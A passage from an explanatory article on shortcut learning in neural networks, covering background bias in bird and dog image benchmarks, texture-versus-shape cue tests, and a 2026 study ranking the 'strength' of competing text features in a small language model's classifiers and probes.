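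Methods that give conflict images more weight could not do so when there were none. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% when conflict images were available, but 15.1% when they were not.

Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing combinations:

1. People mark which patches belong to the bird in 287 images, and a small network learns to do the same for the rest.
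2. The program cuts out each bird, and an image generator fills the hole in the background.
3. During training, the program pastes birds onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes and keeps the bird's label.

This gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% without any original conflict images. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour instead of generated scenery lowered that accuracy by only about 2 points, so breaking the link between background and label evidently mattered more than making the pictures realistic. For drawn shapes, repainting the background also breaks that link. The method needs someone to know that the background is the shortcut feature, and it can place objects where they would never appear.

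The researchers also tested three large models without training them on these datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, 38.0% for SAM3, which finds named objects in pictures, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a model for text and images. They had told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background, and its accuracy dropped significantly without that instruction. CLIP did better on Spawrious, where its worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%, often higher than that of the networks trained for the task. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this partly to the many dog pictures in CLIP's training data. Because the three models were not trained on the pairings in either dataset, any reliance on scenery must come from their earlier training. Low scores on Waterbirds could also mean that a model has not learned which species count as waterbirds.

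### Removing a cue and contradicting it

All these tests change the background and keep the object. To draw broader conclusions about cues, researchers have used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In an influential experiment of this kind, published in 2019, networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture, while people followed shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* disputes how texture bias was measured. The combined images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. The texture also carried colours and pieces of outline. People answered by choosing among silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

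The 2025 study instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. Cutting the picture into 9 squares and shuffling them disrupted the overall shape, and using 36 squares also disrupted local shape. Smoothing the picture reduced texture, and converting it to grey removed colour from the whole picture.

| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
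|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Local shape was the most important cue for every viewer. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 retained when local shape was removed, so a network's design alone does not determine how much it depends on a cue. The researchers concede that shuffling adds artificial edges and that smoothing leaves some texture.

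The small effect of grey images in the 2025 study does not show that networks would ignore a colour that pointed to the wrong class. In the earlier example with grey backgrounds, a network got every image right without the colour cue but still followed colour when colour and shape conflicted.

A network that follows texture when strong texture and shape cues conflict may still need shape to classify ordinary photographs, where texture alone does not identify the class. A ranking such as "colour over shape over texture" therefore holds only for a particular kind of test and set of images.

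### Contests between features of text

In 2026, researchers applied the two-by-two design of the colour and shape experiments to text. For example, they trained a classifier to separate computer code containing Spanish text from English prose, without indicating whether the language or the presence of code mattered. They then tested it on Spanish prose and on code containing English text, and it classified both by language.

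They repeated this with 37 features, each with two values, such as formal or casual, true or false, and capitals or normal letters. Of the possible pairs, 663 could form a complete grid. Training on each grid's two diagonals gave 1,326 contests. Most contests used the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, either adjusting all its weights (fine-tuning) or training a linear probe on its activations.

The result of a contest is the average margin in favour of one feature on the two combinations missing from training. The researchers found that they could give each feature a single number, its *strength*, so that

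margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

If language had a hypothetical strength of 12 and code had 5, the classifier should follow language with a margin of about 7. Chess ratings predict games in much the same way, from the difference between two players' ratings. To test this, the researchers left out one pair, calculated the strengths from the others, and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

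AI agents ran most of the experiments from human designs, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up's author thought at least one conclusion was more likely than not to be wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The data was the greatest concern, because a language model had written most of the passages and the author had only spot-checked them.

Language and the replacement of letters with digits were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training passages were either emotional and false or flat and true. The classifier labelled new passages by their tone, so it grouped a flat passage made up entirely of false sentences with the flat, true ones. A detector for lies could fail in the same way if the lies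 in its training data differed in style from the true statements. In a model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, harmfulness most of all.

For probes, there is a close mathematical parallel with drawn shapes. Let a and b be the changes that two features make to the average activations, so that the two training classes lie at a + b and −a − b. A simple probe measures position along the line between them. A conflict passage at a − b then gets a score proportional to

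(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe relies on whichever feature shifts the activations further. Background colour had an advantage over shape in a weighted sum of pixels for the same reason, with a squared distance of 3,840d² for colour and 46d² for shape.

The parallel is weaker for fine-tuning, where the size of the change in activations predicted a cue's strength less well. A string planted once in a passage could be much stronger than its effect on the average activations suggested, so a network can prefer a cue that doesn't cover most of the input. The text results therefore support the idea that networks consistently prefer some cues to others that are equally predictive, but they don't show that networks prefer colour to shape for the same reason that they prefer language to code. The language model had also been pretrained on a vast amount of text, whereas most networks in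 the drawn-shape experiments started from random weights.

A feature's strength was not entirely fixed, either. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label. The strength ranking also held only partly when six features competed at once.

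The researchers also added counterexamples, labelled by the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training data. The experiments with plain backgrounds didn't settle whether number or share matters. If the result carried over to those experiments, 50 counterexamples would have about the same effect among 1,000 drawings as among 10,000.

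In another test, the researchers added one whole missing combination to the training data and kept the other for the test. With drawn shapes, this would mean adding triangles on yellow but never circles on blue. The classifier handled the unseen combination in 69% of pairs, but it failed systematically when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying. When digits replaced letters throughout the text, adding the extra combination made almost no difference.
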